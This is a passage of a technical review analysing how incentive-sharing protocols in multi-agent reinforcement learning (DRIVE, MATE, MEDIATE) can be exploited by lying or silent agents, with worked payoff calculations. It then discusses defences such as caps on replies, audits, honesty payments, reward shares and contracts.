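Altmann and colleagues argue that unjustified requests are harmless because they usually bring small or positive replies, which the minimum filters out. With two agents, there is only one reply, so the minimum can't filter it out. If the exploited cooperator also sends a request, it reports −3 and the defector, whose average is 0, replies +3. The cooperator then learns from 3 and the defector from −6. In this case, the unjustified request strengthens the incentive to cooperate.

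### A neighbour that always complains

False replies are more dangerous. Suppose agent A plays the running example with agent B, which always cooperates and answers honestly. Agent C does not play, but it exchanges messages with both and answers every request with −4. Again by calculation from the published rule:

| A's behaviour | B's reply | C's reply | A learns from, without C | A learns from, with C |
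|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| Always defects | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 |

Cooperating is better for A by 2 without C, but with C, defecting is better by 1, the same margin as without any protocol. B still objects when A defects, but this makes no difference because A uses only the lowest reply. C doesn't need to reply with −4. Any constant reply below −2 makes defection the better choice, and −3 restores its full advantage.

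C also has an incentive to lie. Each agent subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own shaped reward, so if C uses the same −4 in this calculation that it sent as a reply, its shaped reward rises by 4. An honest agent that learned to choose its replies to raise its shaped reward would soon learn to send negative ones.

In MATE, an agent that objects to everything can likewise override honest replies, but the token size limits how much each objection can lower the receiver's reward. DRIVE has no such limit because its penalties must vary in size to cope with changing rewards.

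Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties through the minimum and undermine cooperation, which they call "a fragility and limitation of DRIVE". For large lies, the example contradicts their claim that misreporting does not break the mechanism while most replies remain truthful. If A had ten honest neighbours like B, the lowest reply would still be C's −4. Their claim that misreporting is no worse for DRIVE than for other incentive-sharing protocols is also doubtful, because a LIO agent cannot send penalties at all and a MATE agent can send only limited ones.

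### How many bad neighbours the protocol tolerates

The paper's most specific claim about robustness comes from graph theory. Two agents are neighbours in the graph if they can exchange messages. A dominating set is a group of agents that includes at least one neighbour of every agent outside it. The domination number is the size of the smallest such group.

Altmann and colleagues argue that a defector that sends its requests honestly still gets a penalty as long as the compliant agents form a dominating set. They define adversaries as agents that never reply truthfully, and conclude that DRIVE tolerates adversaries up to a maximum of N minus the domination number.

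That number is too high even by the paper's own formula, which requires every agent, including the compliant ones, to have a compliant neighbour. An ordinary dominating set requires this only of the agents outside it. In four-agent Coin, all agents can exchange messages with each other, so a single agent is a dominating set and the claim allows three adversaries. But if the only compliant agent defects, no other agent will answer it honestly. The paper says in the same passage that a fully connected group needs two compliant agents, so the limit should be two adversaries.

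The gap can be larger in sparser networks. For six agents in a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, the domination number is 2, and the claim allows four adversaries. Two compliant agents on opposite sides of the ring form a dominating set, but neither has a compliant neighbour. At least four agents must be compliant for every agent to have a compliant neighbour, which leaves room for at most two adversaries.

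Even this is a best case, because the result depends on where the adversaries are. An agent whose two neighbors are both adversaries gets no honest replies.

With this correction, the argument largely holds when neighbours stay silent. The minimum excludes missing replies, so any remaining honest reply can still carry a penalty. In the paper's example of one defector and two exploited cooperators, either cooperator can enforce the penalty if the other doesn't answer.

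Still, a penalty may be too small to change behaviour. Suppose a defector exploits one neighbour, which stays silent, while a second neighbour cooperates with others and averages −1. The second neighbour replies −1 to the defector's report of 0, so the defector learns from −1. It would also learn from −1 if it cooperated, since the reply would then be 0, so the penalty gives it no reason to change. The paper partly acknowledges this by stating that the compliant neighbour must be one whose own returns fall because of the defection.

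The argument fails when neighbours lie. In deriving the threshold, Altmann and colleagues take the minimum over replies from compliant neighbours only. An agent running the protocol cannot tell which neighbours are compliant, so it takes the minimum over all of them. In the example, A, B and C can all exchange messages and A and B comply, so the stricter condition allows one adversary, and C is the only one. A is penalised when it defects, as claimed, but it loses more when it cooperates.

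For lies of this size, one dishonest neighbour can be enough to cancel the protocol's effect on an agent, however many honest neighbours that agent has. The domination number is therefore a guide to how much silence DRIVE can withstand, but is of little use for predicting the effect of dishonesty. A direct experiment would compare four-agent Coin with one agent that always replies −4 to the same game with one agent that never replies. By these calculations, much of the cooperation among the other three should survive the silent agent, but the liar can answer all of their requests and so could remove their reason to leave each other's coins alone.

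## Whether it pays to follow the protocol

Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperation is the dominant strategy under DRIVE for agents that send every request the rules call for. But an agent that has just exploited its partner gains nothing by reporting it. If agents can choose whether to take part, honest cooperation has to earn more than defecting without sending any messages.

### Defecting in silence

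Suppose that in the running example one agent cooperates and follows the protocol, while the other defects and sends no requests. Assume the exploited cooperator also sends none, because it is doing badly. The agents then exchange no messages, and both learn from their original payoffs.

Under DRIVE, the silent defector gets T = 0, while honest cooperation would give it R = −1. It gains 1 by defecting silently, as much as it would gain by defecting without any protocol, so honest mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Under MATE with x = 1, the silent defector also gets 0, but two honest cooperators each get R + 2x = 1. Silent defection therefore gives an agent less shaped reward than honest mutual cooperation whenever x > (T − R)/2, which is 0.5 in this game.

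If defectors never send requests, an agent learns from the following rewards, calculated from the published rules:

| | DRIVE | MATE, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | 1 |
| Only the agent defects | 0 | 0 |
| Only its partner defects | −3 | −3 |
| Both defect | −2 | −2 |

The DRIVE column is the original Prisoner's Dilemma. MATE does better, but silence weakens it too, because an exploited cooperator no longer gets the token that would have raised its reward from −3 to −2. If the partner cooperates with probability p, an agent's own probability of cooperating moves in the direction of 2p − 1, rather than 2p as it does when everyone complies, so it rises only if the partner already cooperates more than half the time.

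The published condition for MATE's token size doesn't guard against silent defection either. With Altmann and colleagues' standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), it allows a token of 1. A silent defector then learns from a reward of 5, the same as each of two honest cooperators.

MATE's advantage also depends on how often cooperators exchange tokens. As they come to expect tokens, they may stop sending requests for a while. In the running example, honest cooperation beats silent defection only if the cooperators exchange tokens in more than half of the rounds. The assumption that an exploited partner sends no requests can also fail. Once the partner has learned to expect −3 per round, its residual is close to zero, so a small error in its value estimate could make it send a request. A defector that accepts this token gets T + x = 1, as much as an honest cooperator.

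There are no experimental figures to set against these calculations, because Phan and colleagues reported only group results for their deviation tests.

### How long the advantage lasts

Altmann and colleagues list the silent defector among their cases and agree that it keeps T while the cooperator gets S. They still argue that it gains no stable advantage, because it may escape the penalty for a time but loses the benefits of mutual exchange.

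In the two-agent game, an agent loses little by abandoning the protocol. Two agents that cooperate equally send each other replies of 0. A request raises the sender's reward only if all its neighbours have been averaging more than the sender has just earned, which is rarely true for a successful defector.

The claim is also more convincing because the partner keeps learning. An exploited partner gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so it moves towards defection. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the silent defector averages −2(1 − p), which is better than the −1 of mutual cooperation only when p is above one half. At the learning speed of the earlier LIO example, p falls from one to one half after five updates, and from then on the silent defector does worse than if both had cooperated.

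However, this is also true of naive learners, and they defect anyway. A temporary advantage is enough to make an agent stop cooperating, so the advantage's instability protects DRIVE no more than it protects the original game.

In a larger group, the advantage could last longer. In four-agent Coin, for example, three honest agents might leave each other's coins alone while a silent fourth agent takes its own coins and half of everyone else's. The silent agent would average about 0.63 per coin, compared with 0.25 under full cooperation, and each of the others about −0.13 (calculated from the rules of Coin). The honest agents cannot retaliate against only the silent agent. If they start taking any coin they can reach, they also harm each other, and the protocol penalises them for it.

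Altmann and colleagues concede part of this in their appendix, where they write that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests. They expect such agents to push the group gradually towards the behaviour of naive learners, without a sudden collapse. But a protocol can also discourage silence by withholding a reward, and MATE does this when its token is large enough to make honest cooperation worth more than silent defection.

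### Following only the steps that pay

An agent could also take part selectively. Under DRIVE, an agent that answers a request subtracts its reply from its own reward. An exploited cooperator therefore gains by answering the defector's request, because its reply is negative. If the cooperator sends a request too, an honest reply from the defector is positive and lowers the defector's shaped reward. A selfish agent would answer requests when its honest reply is negative and ignore them when it is positive.

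Altmann and colleagues consider it irrational for an agent to deliberately not respond, because it gives up the benefits of reciprocity. By their formula, this is true of withholding a negative reply but not a positive one.

If both agents in a pair are selective, the exchange stops. Only the worse-off agent gains by sending a request, and its better-off partner would lose by answering. Because DRIVE is budget-balanced between two agents, every exchange that changes their rewards benefits one at the other's expense, and the loser can decline.

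In MATE, two contented agents both gain from exchanging tokens, since neither loses reward by sending them. Answering a request does not change the answering agent's own reward, so that agent has no reason to refuse.

### What the owner gains

All these comparisons use the shaped reward, but an agent's owner usually cares about the environment reward, such as deliveries made or electricity saved. The tokens in MATE exist only in the training data, and the owner can't spend them.

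When two MATE agents cooperate in the running example, each can learn from a reward of 1 while its owner gets −1. If one owner switches the protocol off, its agent loses the tokens, but these are worth nothing to the owner. Once the agent has learned to defect, the owner gets 0 per round instead of −1 for as long as the partner cooperates. The loss of tokens that deters a silent learner therefore doesn't deter an owner from switching the protocol off.

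The owner still has to consider how its partner will respond. If the owner switches the protocol off and the partner keeps learning, both will probably end up defecting and earning −2. An owner that values all future rounds equally should therefore leave the protocol on. Switching it off is better if the owner cares mostly about the near future. If the partner cooperates for a while and then defects for good, the owner gains from switching off when more than half of the total weight it gives to present and future rounds falls on rounds before the partner defects.

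An owner also gains by defecting if the partner's policy is frozen after training and cannot react. The owner could follow the protocol during training and, once the partner is frozen, replace its own agent with one that defects.

Timing also matters in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), which analyses firms that let algorithms set their prices. In its model, the algorithms always converge to the competitive equilibrium, whatever their learning rates. But the firms earn profits while the algorithms are converging, so each firm chooses its algorithm's learning rate to maximize its profits during that period.

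### Owners who mislead their own agents

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) provides a general model of this kind of choice. Each user tells their own learning agent some of the values that determine its rewards, such as production costs. The agents then play a game repeatedly, and each tries to do well according to the values it was given. The user's payoff is the average result according to the true values. The users are therefore playing a game among themselves, which the paper calls a meta-game, and their moves are what they tell their agents.

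The agents minimise regret, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as if they had always played the single action that turned out best. The values an agent is given change how it plays, and the other agents adapt to that, so giving it the true values is not necessarily best.

The main result concerns games in which one player has a dominant strategy. If committing to an action first and letting the other player respond would give a different outcome from the ordinary equilibrium, this player gains by misleading its own agent about its values, provided it can misstate them freely enough.

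Their example of two competing firms shows what can follow. Each firm chooses a quantity, the market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to produce. The firms can tell their agents a different cost:

| Costs given to the agents | Quantities | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true (1/2) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 understates (3/8) | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
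| Both understate (2/5) | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

(The quantities in the middle row and firm 2's profit there are calculated from the paper's formulas.) Firm 1's agent overproduces because it is working from an understated cost. Firm 2's agent responds by cutting back, and firm 1 gains more from that than it loses by overproducing. But firm 2 has the same incentive to understate its cost, and when both firms do so, both earn less than if they had been truthful, so the users face a dilemma of their own.

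Misleading one's agent does not always leave users worse off. In one of the paper's other examples, both users do better than they would with truthful reports, and in a class of games resembling matching pennies, the equilibrium payoffs stay the same.

Owners face a similar choice under an incentive-sharing protocol, because they decide whether their agents learn from incoming messages. According to the main result, an owner in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma has no reason to mislead its agent, since committing to cooperate would only invite exploitation. The situation is different when the partner follows DRIVE, because the messages the owner's agent sends affect what the partner learns.

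Suppose one owner makes its agent defect in every round and truthfully report its reward, but ignore the replies. The honest partner then faces the following rewards, again calculated from the published rule:

| Honest partner | Earns from the game | Learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −3 | 0 |
| Always defects | −2 | −2 |

The partner has no incentive to stop cooperating. Its learning signal is higher than the −1 it would receive in honest mutual cooperation, even though its owner loses an extra 2 per round. The defector's owner gets 0 per round for as long as the partner follows the protocol.

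This exploitation could be more stable than silent defection, because the honest reports compensate the partner with reward that exists only in training. It resembles the earlier attack on LIO in which the adversary ignored incoming incentives but kept sending its own. Altmann and colleagues do not include it in their list of deviations, which assumes that agents apply the replies they receive. A simple test would be to train an honest DRIVE agent against such a defector and record the honest agent's environment reward separately from its shaped reward.

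MATE is less exposed at the usual token size of x = 1. A partner exploited in this way then learns from a reward of −3 + 1 = −2 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects, so it has no reason to prefer cooperation. With a token of 2, it would learn from a reward of −1 if it cooperated, so it could remain exploited.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove their theorems for regret-minimising agents in repeated games and leave reinforcement learners in games with changing states, such as Coin and Harvest, to future work. Researchers have since applied the meta-game to language models. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) analyses how deployers choose which model plays for them, and *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses models that guide whole populations of players.

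### Created rewards and budget balance

Owners would have more reason to take part if the rewards were worth something to them. But someone would then have to pay for the rewards, so budget balance would matter.

MATE makes joining attractive to learners by creating rewards. When two agents in the running example cooperate and exchange tokens, their rewards from the game total −2 per round, but their shaped rewards total +2. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that creating reward fundamentally changes the game. They calculate that MATE can add at most 2Nx per step in a group of N agents with tokens of size x, because each agent counts only one request and one response. If agents instead summed all incoming rewards, the total added could reach N²x. With 12 agents and tokens of size 1, the limits are 24 and 144. Even the smaller amount can distract agents from their task. In Harvest, large tokens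 led most agents to stop collecting apples.

A budget-balanced protocol redistributes rewards without changing their total. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes one such protocol, in which agents agree in advance to share a fixed part of their rewards. Each agent keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the running example, a defector whose partner cooperates would get 0 × s − 3(1 − s). This is less than the −1 from mutual cooperation if s is below 2/3, so each agent has to give away more than a third of its reward.

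Larger groups may need to share much more. In one of the team's seven-agent games, the average total reward rose from 295 to 540 when agents kept 29% of their own rewards instead of 33%.

A transfer can be budget-balanced without being real. Transfers in two-agent DRIVE are balanced, but they change only the rewards the agents learn from. The agents' rewards must also be in comparable units. Phan and colleagues point out that a coin or an apple is worth the same to every agent in their work, and that agents with different values would need some way to convert between those values.

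A mechanism can balance its budget and also guarantee that nobody loses by joining. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a mechanism does both, leaving every agent with at least its payoff in the original equilibrium. In the running example, the total payoff is −4 under mutual defection and −2 under mutual cooperation. Splitting the surplus of 2 equally leaves each agent with −1 instead of −2.

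This guarantee compares joining with having no mechanism. An agent deciding whether to join may instead compare joining with staying out while its partner cooperates, which gives it a reward of 0. No budget-balanced protocol can give both agents that much, because their total reward in the game never exceeds −2. MATE can offer each learner 1 only because it creates the extra reward.

### Payments that owners really make

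*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses payments that users fund themselves. Each user first chooses a payment policy, which sets how much their agent will pay another agent after each possible outcome. The policies then stay fixed while the agents learn to play the game.

In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1/3. Player 1 offers to pay player 2 slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating. Player 2's agent learns to cooperate, while player 1's agent defects and earns 2 before the payment. Player 1 ends up with almost 5/3 and player 2 with slightly more than 1/3, so both do better than without payments. The paper proves that in two-player games, equilibria with payments never leave either player worse off than in the game without payments.

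Real payments could even support mutual cooperation in the running example. Suppose each owner pays 1.1 whenever the other agent cooperates. Cooperating then earns an agent 0.1 more than defecting, whatever its partner does. When both agents cooperate, the payments cancel out and each owner gets −1. Neither owner could gain more than 0.1 by choosing a different payment policy (calculated from the paper's model).

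But this works only if the owners pay. An owner that stops paying while its partner still cooperates and pays gets −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 per round instead of −1. This gain of 1.1 is slightly more than the 1 it could originally gain by defecting, and it lasts until the other agent learns that cooperating is no longer worthwhile. The model rules this out by keeping the payment policies fixed. In practice, the owners would need something like a binding contract or money deposited in advance.

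Enforceable payments can also harm people outside the group. Kolumbus and colleagues show that bidders in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, can reach an equilibrium in which the strongest bidder pays the others to bid zero. The bidders then keep the full value of the item, and the seller gets nothing.

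## Defences: limits, agreed values and honest reporting

The simplest defence is for a receiver to limit how far any one message can change its shaped reward, which needs no help from the other agents. In DRIVE, for example, agents could cap every reply at 1.5 in either direction. By calculation from the published rule, cooperating would still give the higher reward in the running example. Against a cooperator, defecting would yield 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, compared with −1 for cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating would yield −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, compared with −2 for defecting. Any limit above 1, the gain from defecting, has this effect.

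Such a limit would stop the largest false reports. A defector that reported a reward of −100 would learn from 1.5 instead of 97, and its victim from −4.5 instead of −100. Agents could also refuse to send positive replies, which would do honest agents little harm. A defector that reported −5 would then learn from 0, which is better than the −3 it gets for telling the truth but no better than staying silent.

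Limits do much less against a neighbour that always complains. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the liar C would send −1.5 every time, and B's honest objection could not be lower than that. A would learn from −2.5 when it cooperates and −1.5 when it defects, so defecting would again be better by 1. The limit reduces how much A loses, but A still has no reason to cooperate.

The drawback of a limit is that someone has to choose it, and a good choice depends on the task. If all payoffs grew fivefold, as they did in one of the DRIVE tests, the gain from defecting would be 5 and a penalty of 1.5 would be too small to deter it. DRIVE would then lose its main advantage over MATE. LIO's limit on payments was too low in Harvest for the same reason.

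### Combining replies from several neighbours

A different aggregation rule could reduce a single liar's influence. MATE and DRIVE both take the minimum of the replies. An agent could instead take the mean, the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Suppose an agent has five neighbours and can gain 1 by harming one of them. The victim replies −3 and honest bystanders reply 0. If there is a liar among the bystanders, it always replies −4. The rules then give the following penalties, which are calculations and not experimental results:

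| Rule | Harms one neighbour, no liar | Harms nobody, one liar | Harms one neighbour, one liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| Mean | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Without a liar, only the minimum deters the agent, because only its penalty exceeds the gain of 1. The victim's value has no effect on the median or the trimmed mean. With a liar, none of the rules works. Under the minimum, the agent gets −4 whatever it does. Under the mean, harming the neighbour adds a penalty of only 0.6. The trimmed mean comes closest because it discards the liar's −4 as the lowest value and counts the victim's −3, but the added penalty of 1 only equals the gain.

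The median does better when an action harms most of the neighbours. If three of the five neighbours are harmed and none is a liar, the replies are −3, −3, −3, 0 and 0, and all four rules give a penalty above 1. If one of the two bystanders is a liar, harming the three neighbours raises the agent's penalty by 3 under the median or the trimmed mean and by 1.8 under the mean, but still does not raise it under the minimum.

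The right rule therefore depends on how many agents each defection harms. In Coin, each theft has one victim, so a median would protect nobody. Overharvesting in Harvest harms everyone nearby, so a median could deter it even with a few liars in the group. But no rule that uses only the reported numbers can both protect a lone victim and resist a lone liar. A liar that replies −3 sends the same message as a real victim, so the rule has to treat them the same way. Telling them apart requires other information, such as what happened in the game or how the neighbour has behaved before.

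### Agreeing on a token size

In MATE, an agent can gain influence by sending larger tokens than its partner. *MEDIATE*, which Altmann and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, has the agents agree on a common token size during training.

Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every epoch of ten episodes:

1. It averages its value estimates over each episode and takes the median of the ten averages.
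2. It calculates the relative change in this median since the previous epoch.
3. It multiplies that change by 0.1 and by the size of the lowest reward it has ever received, and adds the result to its token. The token cannot fall below zero.

Suppose that, in the running example, an agent's median falls from −20 to −22 and its lowest reward so far is −3. The relative change is 10%, so the token grows by 0.1 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.03. Because this change scales with the size of the lowest reward, tokens change more slowly in tasks with small rewards.

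The agents then average their tokens using additive secret sharing, a method that reveals a total without revealing the numbers in it. Each agent splits its token into random parts that add up to the token, keeps one part and sends one to each neighbour. Here is an example with three agents:

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
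| From B | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| From C | 2.0 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

Each agent adds up the parts it holds and sends the sum to the others. All three can then calculate the total of 3.6 and the average of 1.2 without seeing each other's tokens. With only two agents, this gives no privacy, since each can subtract its own token from the total to find the other's. In Harvest, where agents are often out of range, they forward the sums to each other over several time steps.

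Altmann and colleagues tested two versions. In the synchronised version, every agent replaces its own token with the agreed one before the next adjustment. In the isolated version, each agent uses the agreed token for its exchanges but keeps adjusting its private one.

Agreeing on a token size made a large difference in six-agent Coin. Agents that adjusted their tokens separately had an average own-coin rate of 0.18 over eight random seeds, barely above the 0.16 of naive learners. With agreement, the average was 0.41 for the isolated version of *MEDIATE* and 0.50 for the synchronised version, compared with 0.39 for MATE with a fixed token of 1. Results for both versions varied widely, so their advantage over MATE is uncertain. In two-agent Coin with the smaller rewards, agents that adjusted their tokens separately already reached 0.86, and agreement raised this to at least 0.93. In Harvest,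 *MEDIATE* did about as well as naive learning.

None of these tests included a dishonest agent, and the paper calls for evaluations with adversaries. The averaging rule shows how much damage one could do. In a group of N agents, an error of e in one agent's input changes the agreed token by e/N, and nothing limits e. Suppose three honest agents in four-agent Coin each have a token of 1. By the earlier calculation, tokens work in this game if they are larger than 0.5 and smaller than 2. The fourth agent can push the agreed value out of this range as follows:

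| False input | Agreed token | Likely effect in Coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | Cooperation survives |
| −1 | 0.5 | Objections become too weak |
| 5 | 2 | Tokens become bribes |
| 13 | 4 | Tokens become larger bribes |

An honest token is never negative, but the others cannot see that the fourth agent's input is −1. They receive only parts of it, which are random to keep every agent's input secret and may be negative even when the input is not. A single input of 13 would not distort a median, but agents cannot calculate a median from a total.

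The synchronised version is more vulnerable to repeated lies. Each honest agent starts the next epoch from the agreed token, so a liar that always reports 1 more than the current value would raise the token by 0.25 per epoch, taking it from 1 to 2 in four epochs without any extreme input. This calculation ignores the honest agents' own adjustments. In the isolated version, the honest agents' inputs stay near 1, and the same lie has no lasting effect.

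A liar could also tamper with the sums. If it adds 4 to the sum it sends to one neighbour in a group of four, that neighbour's token ends up 1 larger than everyone else's. The agents then have unequal tokens without knowing it, which the agreement was supposed to prevent. A network fault could also distort the result. In the three-agent example, losing the part C sends to A, which is 2.0, would reduce the agreed token from 1.2 to about 0.53.

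### Payments that discourage exaggeration

An agent has less reason to lie if it loses more by lying than it gains. Researchers have designed a scheme based on this idea for shared model training, in which agents with separate data train a common model by exchanging its parameters. The results show what a scheme for honest reporting needs, but they do not apply directly to incentive-sharing protocols, because agents do not exchange rewards as part of the task.

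Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, begin with a simple case in which N agents estimate the average of all their data. Each repeatedly nudges the shared estimate towards its own data. An agent that multiplies all its nudges by a factor a > 1 pulls the result towards itself. Their lemma shows that after enough training, this changes the agent's squared error, measured against its own average, by a factor of

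(N/(a + N − 1))².

The group's mean squared error rises by ((a − 1)/(a + N − 1))² d², where d is the distance between the agent's average and the true overall average.

For example, suppose nine agents have data that average 0, and a tenth agent's data average 10. The true overall average is 1, so d is 9. The tenth agent's exaggeration has these effects, calculated from the lemma:

| Factor a | Final estimate | Tenth agent's squared error | Group's mean squared error |
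|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 1.00 | 81.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 66.9 | 9.7 |
| 11 | 5.50 | 20.3 | 29.3 |

When the agent doubles its updates, its own error falls by 17%, while the group's error rises by 7%. When it multiplies them by 11, it has slightly more influence than all the others combined, and the group's error more than triples.

Chen and Wang's remedy is a payment between each pair of neighbours after every training step. For each of the two agents, they calculate how abruptly its parameters θ have changed course:

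Δ = ‖θ(next) − 2θ(now) + θ(previous)‖².

The agent with the larger Δ pays the other agent C times the difference between their Δ values. If one agent's parameter goes from 4 to 5 to 7 and its neighbour's goes from 4 to 5 to 6, their Δ values are 1 and 0, so the first agent pays C. An agent whose updates are exaggerated or noisy has a larger Δ and so pays more. The payments are budget-balanced because they go directly from one agent to the other.

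No central authority has to calculate the payments, because neighbours already exchange parameters to train the model and can each use them to check the amount. DRIVE has no such check, because neighbours cannot see the actual reward behind an agent's report.

Chen and Wang prove that, with a suitable C, the amount of manipulation that can benefit an agent shrinks towards zero as training goes on. If the other agents are honest, the total an agent can gain by manipulating its updates stays finite, however long training lasts. The model also converges to the correct solution when the training problem is convex, meaning that its error surface has no separate valleys where training could get stuck.

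In the experiments, two of five agents could exaggerate or add noise while the group trained neural networks to recognise handwritten characters and predict text from Shakespeare. Both kinds of manipulation benefited the agents who used them when there were no payments, but honesty was the best strategy with a large enough C. This is encouraging because the proofs do not cover neural network training, which is not a convex problem.

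Stronger honesty requires larger payments. In the paper's formula, halving the manipulation that the scheme tolerates doubles C, and agents may be unwilling to join if the payments get too high. An honest agent with unusual data might also have to pay its neighbours early in training, although Chen and Wang show that expected payments approach zero when all agents are honest.

The scheme assumes that no agent is malicious. Chen and Wang note that an agent could collect payments by consistently making very small updates, though the resulting model would reflect that agent's data poorly. A selfish agent would not want such a model, but a saboteur might. The paper also assumes that agents pay what they owe.

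### Random audits

If neighbours cannot check a report, an auditor might be able to. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) test random audits on a related problem, in which agents withhold reports rather than send false ones. Their agents share a reward for completed tasks, some of which are unsafe. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the whole team then loses the reward. An auditor checks some agents at random and fines those that witnessed an unsafe task and stayed silent. The paper assumes that these checks always detect a withheld report.

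The main finding is that fines large enough to make honesty optimal may still fail to teach it. Suppose all agents use one shared policy and each stays silent with probability p. If every task has k witnesses, the team's expected reward is

Bp^k − Dp,

where B is the total reward for the unsafe tasks and D is the total expected cost of silence, including fines. With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, a team that always reports earns 0, and one that never reports earns −0.5. But when p is above about 0.72, the reward rises as p rises, so a policy-gradient learner that starts there becomes even more silent.

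This happens because one report is enough to stop a task. When everyone is silent, each of the four witnesses would lose the team the full reward by reporting. The learning step adds up these four losses, although the team can lose the reward only once. Agents can therefore get stuck staying silent until D exceeds kB, which is 4 here instead of 1.

Casheekar and Tangirala found a solution that needs fewer audits: give the witnesses of the same task separate networks. Each agent's chance of an audit stays fixed throughout training, but one group faces high enough expected fines to learn to report whatever the others do. Once it reports, the other groups no longer gain from staying silent on its tasks, so the auditor can plan fewer audits for them from the start. In 48 runs that started from learned silence, agents grouped this way completed 51% of the unsafe tasks, compared with 85% for random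 groups of the same size under the same audits. Only 9 runs fully recovered, meaning that the agents completed less than 1% of the unsafe tasks and at least 90% of the legitimate ones. Eight times the audit budget raised that number to 44.

Which agents were audited mattered as much as the audit budget. In a separate test with 192 runs per method, agents completed nearly all the unsafe tasks when every agent had the same chance of an audit. When the researchers kept the same budget but chose which agents to audit based on each agent's condition, the share fell to 57%.

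An audit of DRIVE would have to compare reported rewards with actual ones. For each unit by which a defector understates its reward, its shaped reward rises by 1. If the auditor checks one report in ten, the fine must therefore be more than ten times the understatement (calculated from the published rule). A fixed fine would not work, because an agent could always tell a lie big enough to be worth the risk. A protocol deviator can also leave a fine out of its shaped reward, just as it can leave out a neighbour's objection, so the auditor would have to charge the agent's owner or deduct the fine from the environment reward.

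### Reward shares and binding contracts

Some arrangements avoid reports by changing what agents earn. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023), agents can trade shares in each other's rewards. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents can sign contracts that transfer reward under agreed conditions.

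In the running example, the two can have the same effect. If each agent owns half of the other's reward, a defector and its victim split 0 and −3 equally and get −1.5 each. If they instead sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5, they also get −1.5 each. Either way, the row player receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect | −1.5 | −2 |

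Cooperating is now better by 0.5 in both columns.

Kölle and colleagues found that whether agents learned to cooperate depended on how they could leave the sharing arrangement. In one version, the agents decided at every step whether to share, and sharing required both to agree. They learned to defect, because an agent could refuse to share in the same step it defected. In another version, each agent started with all of its own shares and could trade them in blocks of 50%. Every trade needed both agents' consent, including a trade that returned shares to their original owners. These agents first drifted towards mutual defection, then learned to cooperate. With blocks of 10%, each ended up with about 40% of its own reward and 60% of the other's.

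Shares also reduce the harm from a partner that defects anyway. With shares of 40% and 60%, the defector gets −1.8 and the victim gets −1.2 instead of −3 (calculated from the payoff table). However, an adversary can refuse to trade, which leaves the game unchanged.

In Cleanup, Kölle and colleagues had two agents each name the percentage of their own reward they wanted to keep for the episode. The higher figure applied to both, so neither could force the other to share more than it wanted. The agents learned to divide the work and reached a joint reward of about 11, but it was unclear whether this was stable. Kölle and colleagues see no obvious way for an agent to use the shares to exploit others, but they did not test this with an adversary. Their simulation also pays out the shares automatically. If agents had to declare their own earnings, they could hide them.

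In Christoffersen and colleagues' version of contracting, one agent proposes a contract before the game begins, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts. If any agent refuses, the whole group plays the original game, where selfish agents get −2 each. An agent that refuses therefore cannot get the 0 that a silent defector gets from a partner that already follows DRIVE or MATE.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents can observe the full state of the game and the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, selfish agents always reach the highest possible total reward. The proof considers only equilibria without empty threats, such as an agent threatening to reject a contract that would benefit it. The contract may need very large transfers, and the theorem allows transfers up to the biggest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 300 in the running example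 with γ = 0.99.

The result can be very unfair. The proposer can offer the others just enough to make them accept, and keep the rest. In the running example, it could charge its partner 1 for signing, leaving itself with 0 and the partner with −2, which is what the partner would get without a contract. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve this, because it removes the guarantee of the highest total. Designers can restrict the size of transfers, but this may also reduce the total.

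The experiments covered five games with two, four or eight agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts produced full cooperation at every group size, while selfish agents did not cooperate, with or without gifts. In larger games, agents had trouble working out the value of a contract, so the researchers first trained them on randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which ones to propose and accept. This gave higher total rewards than gifting or selfish learning in Cleanup and Harvest, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much space that they hardly competed.

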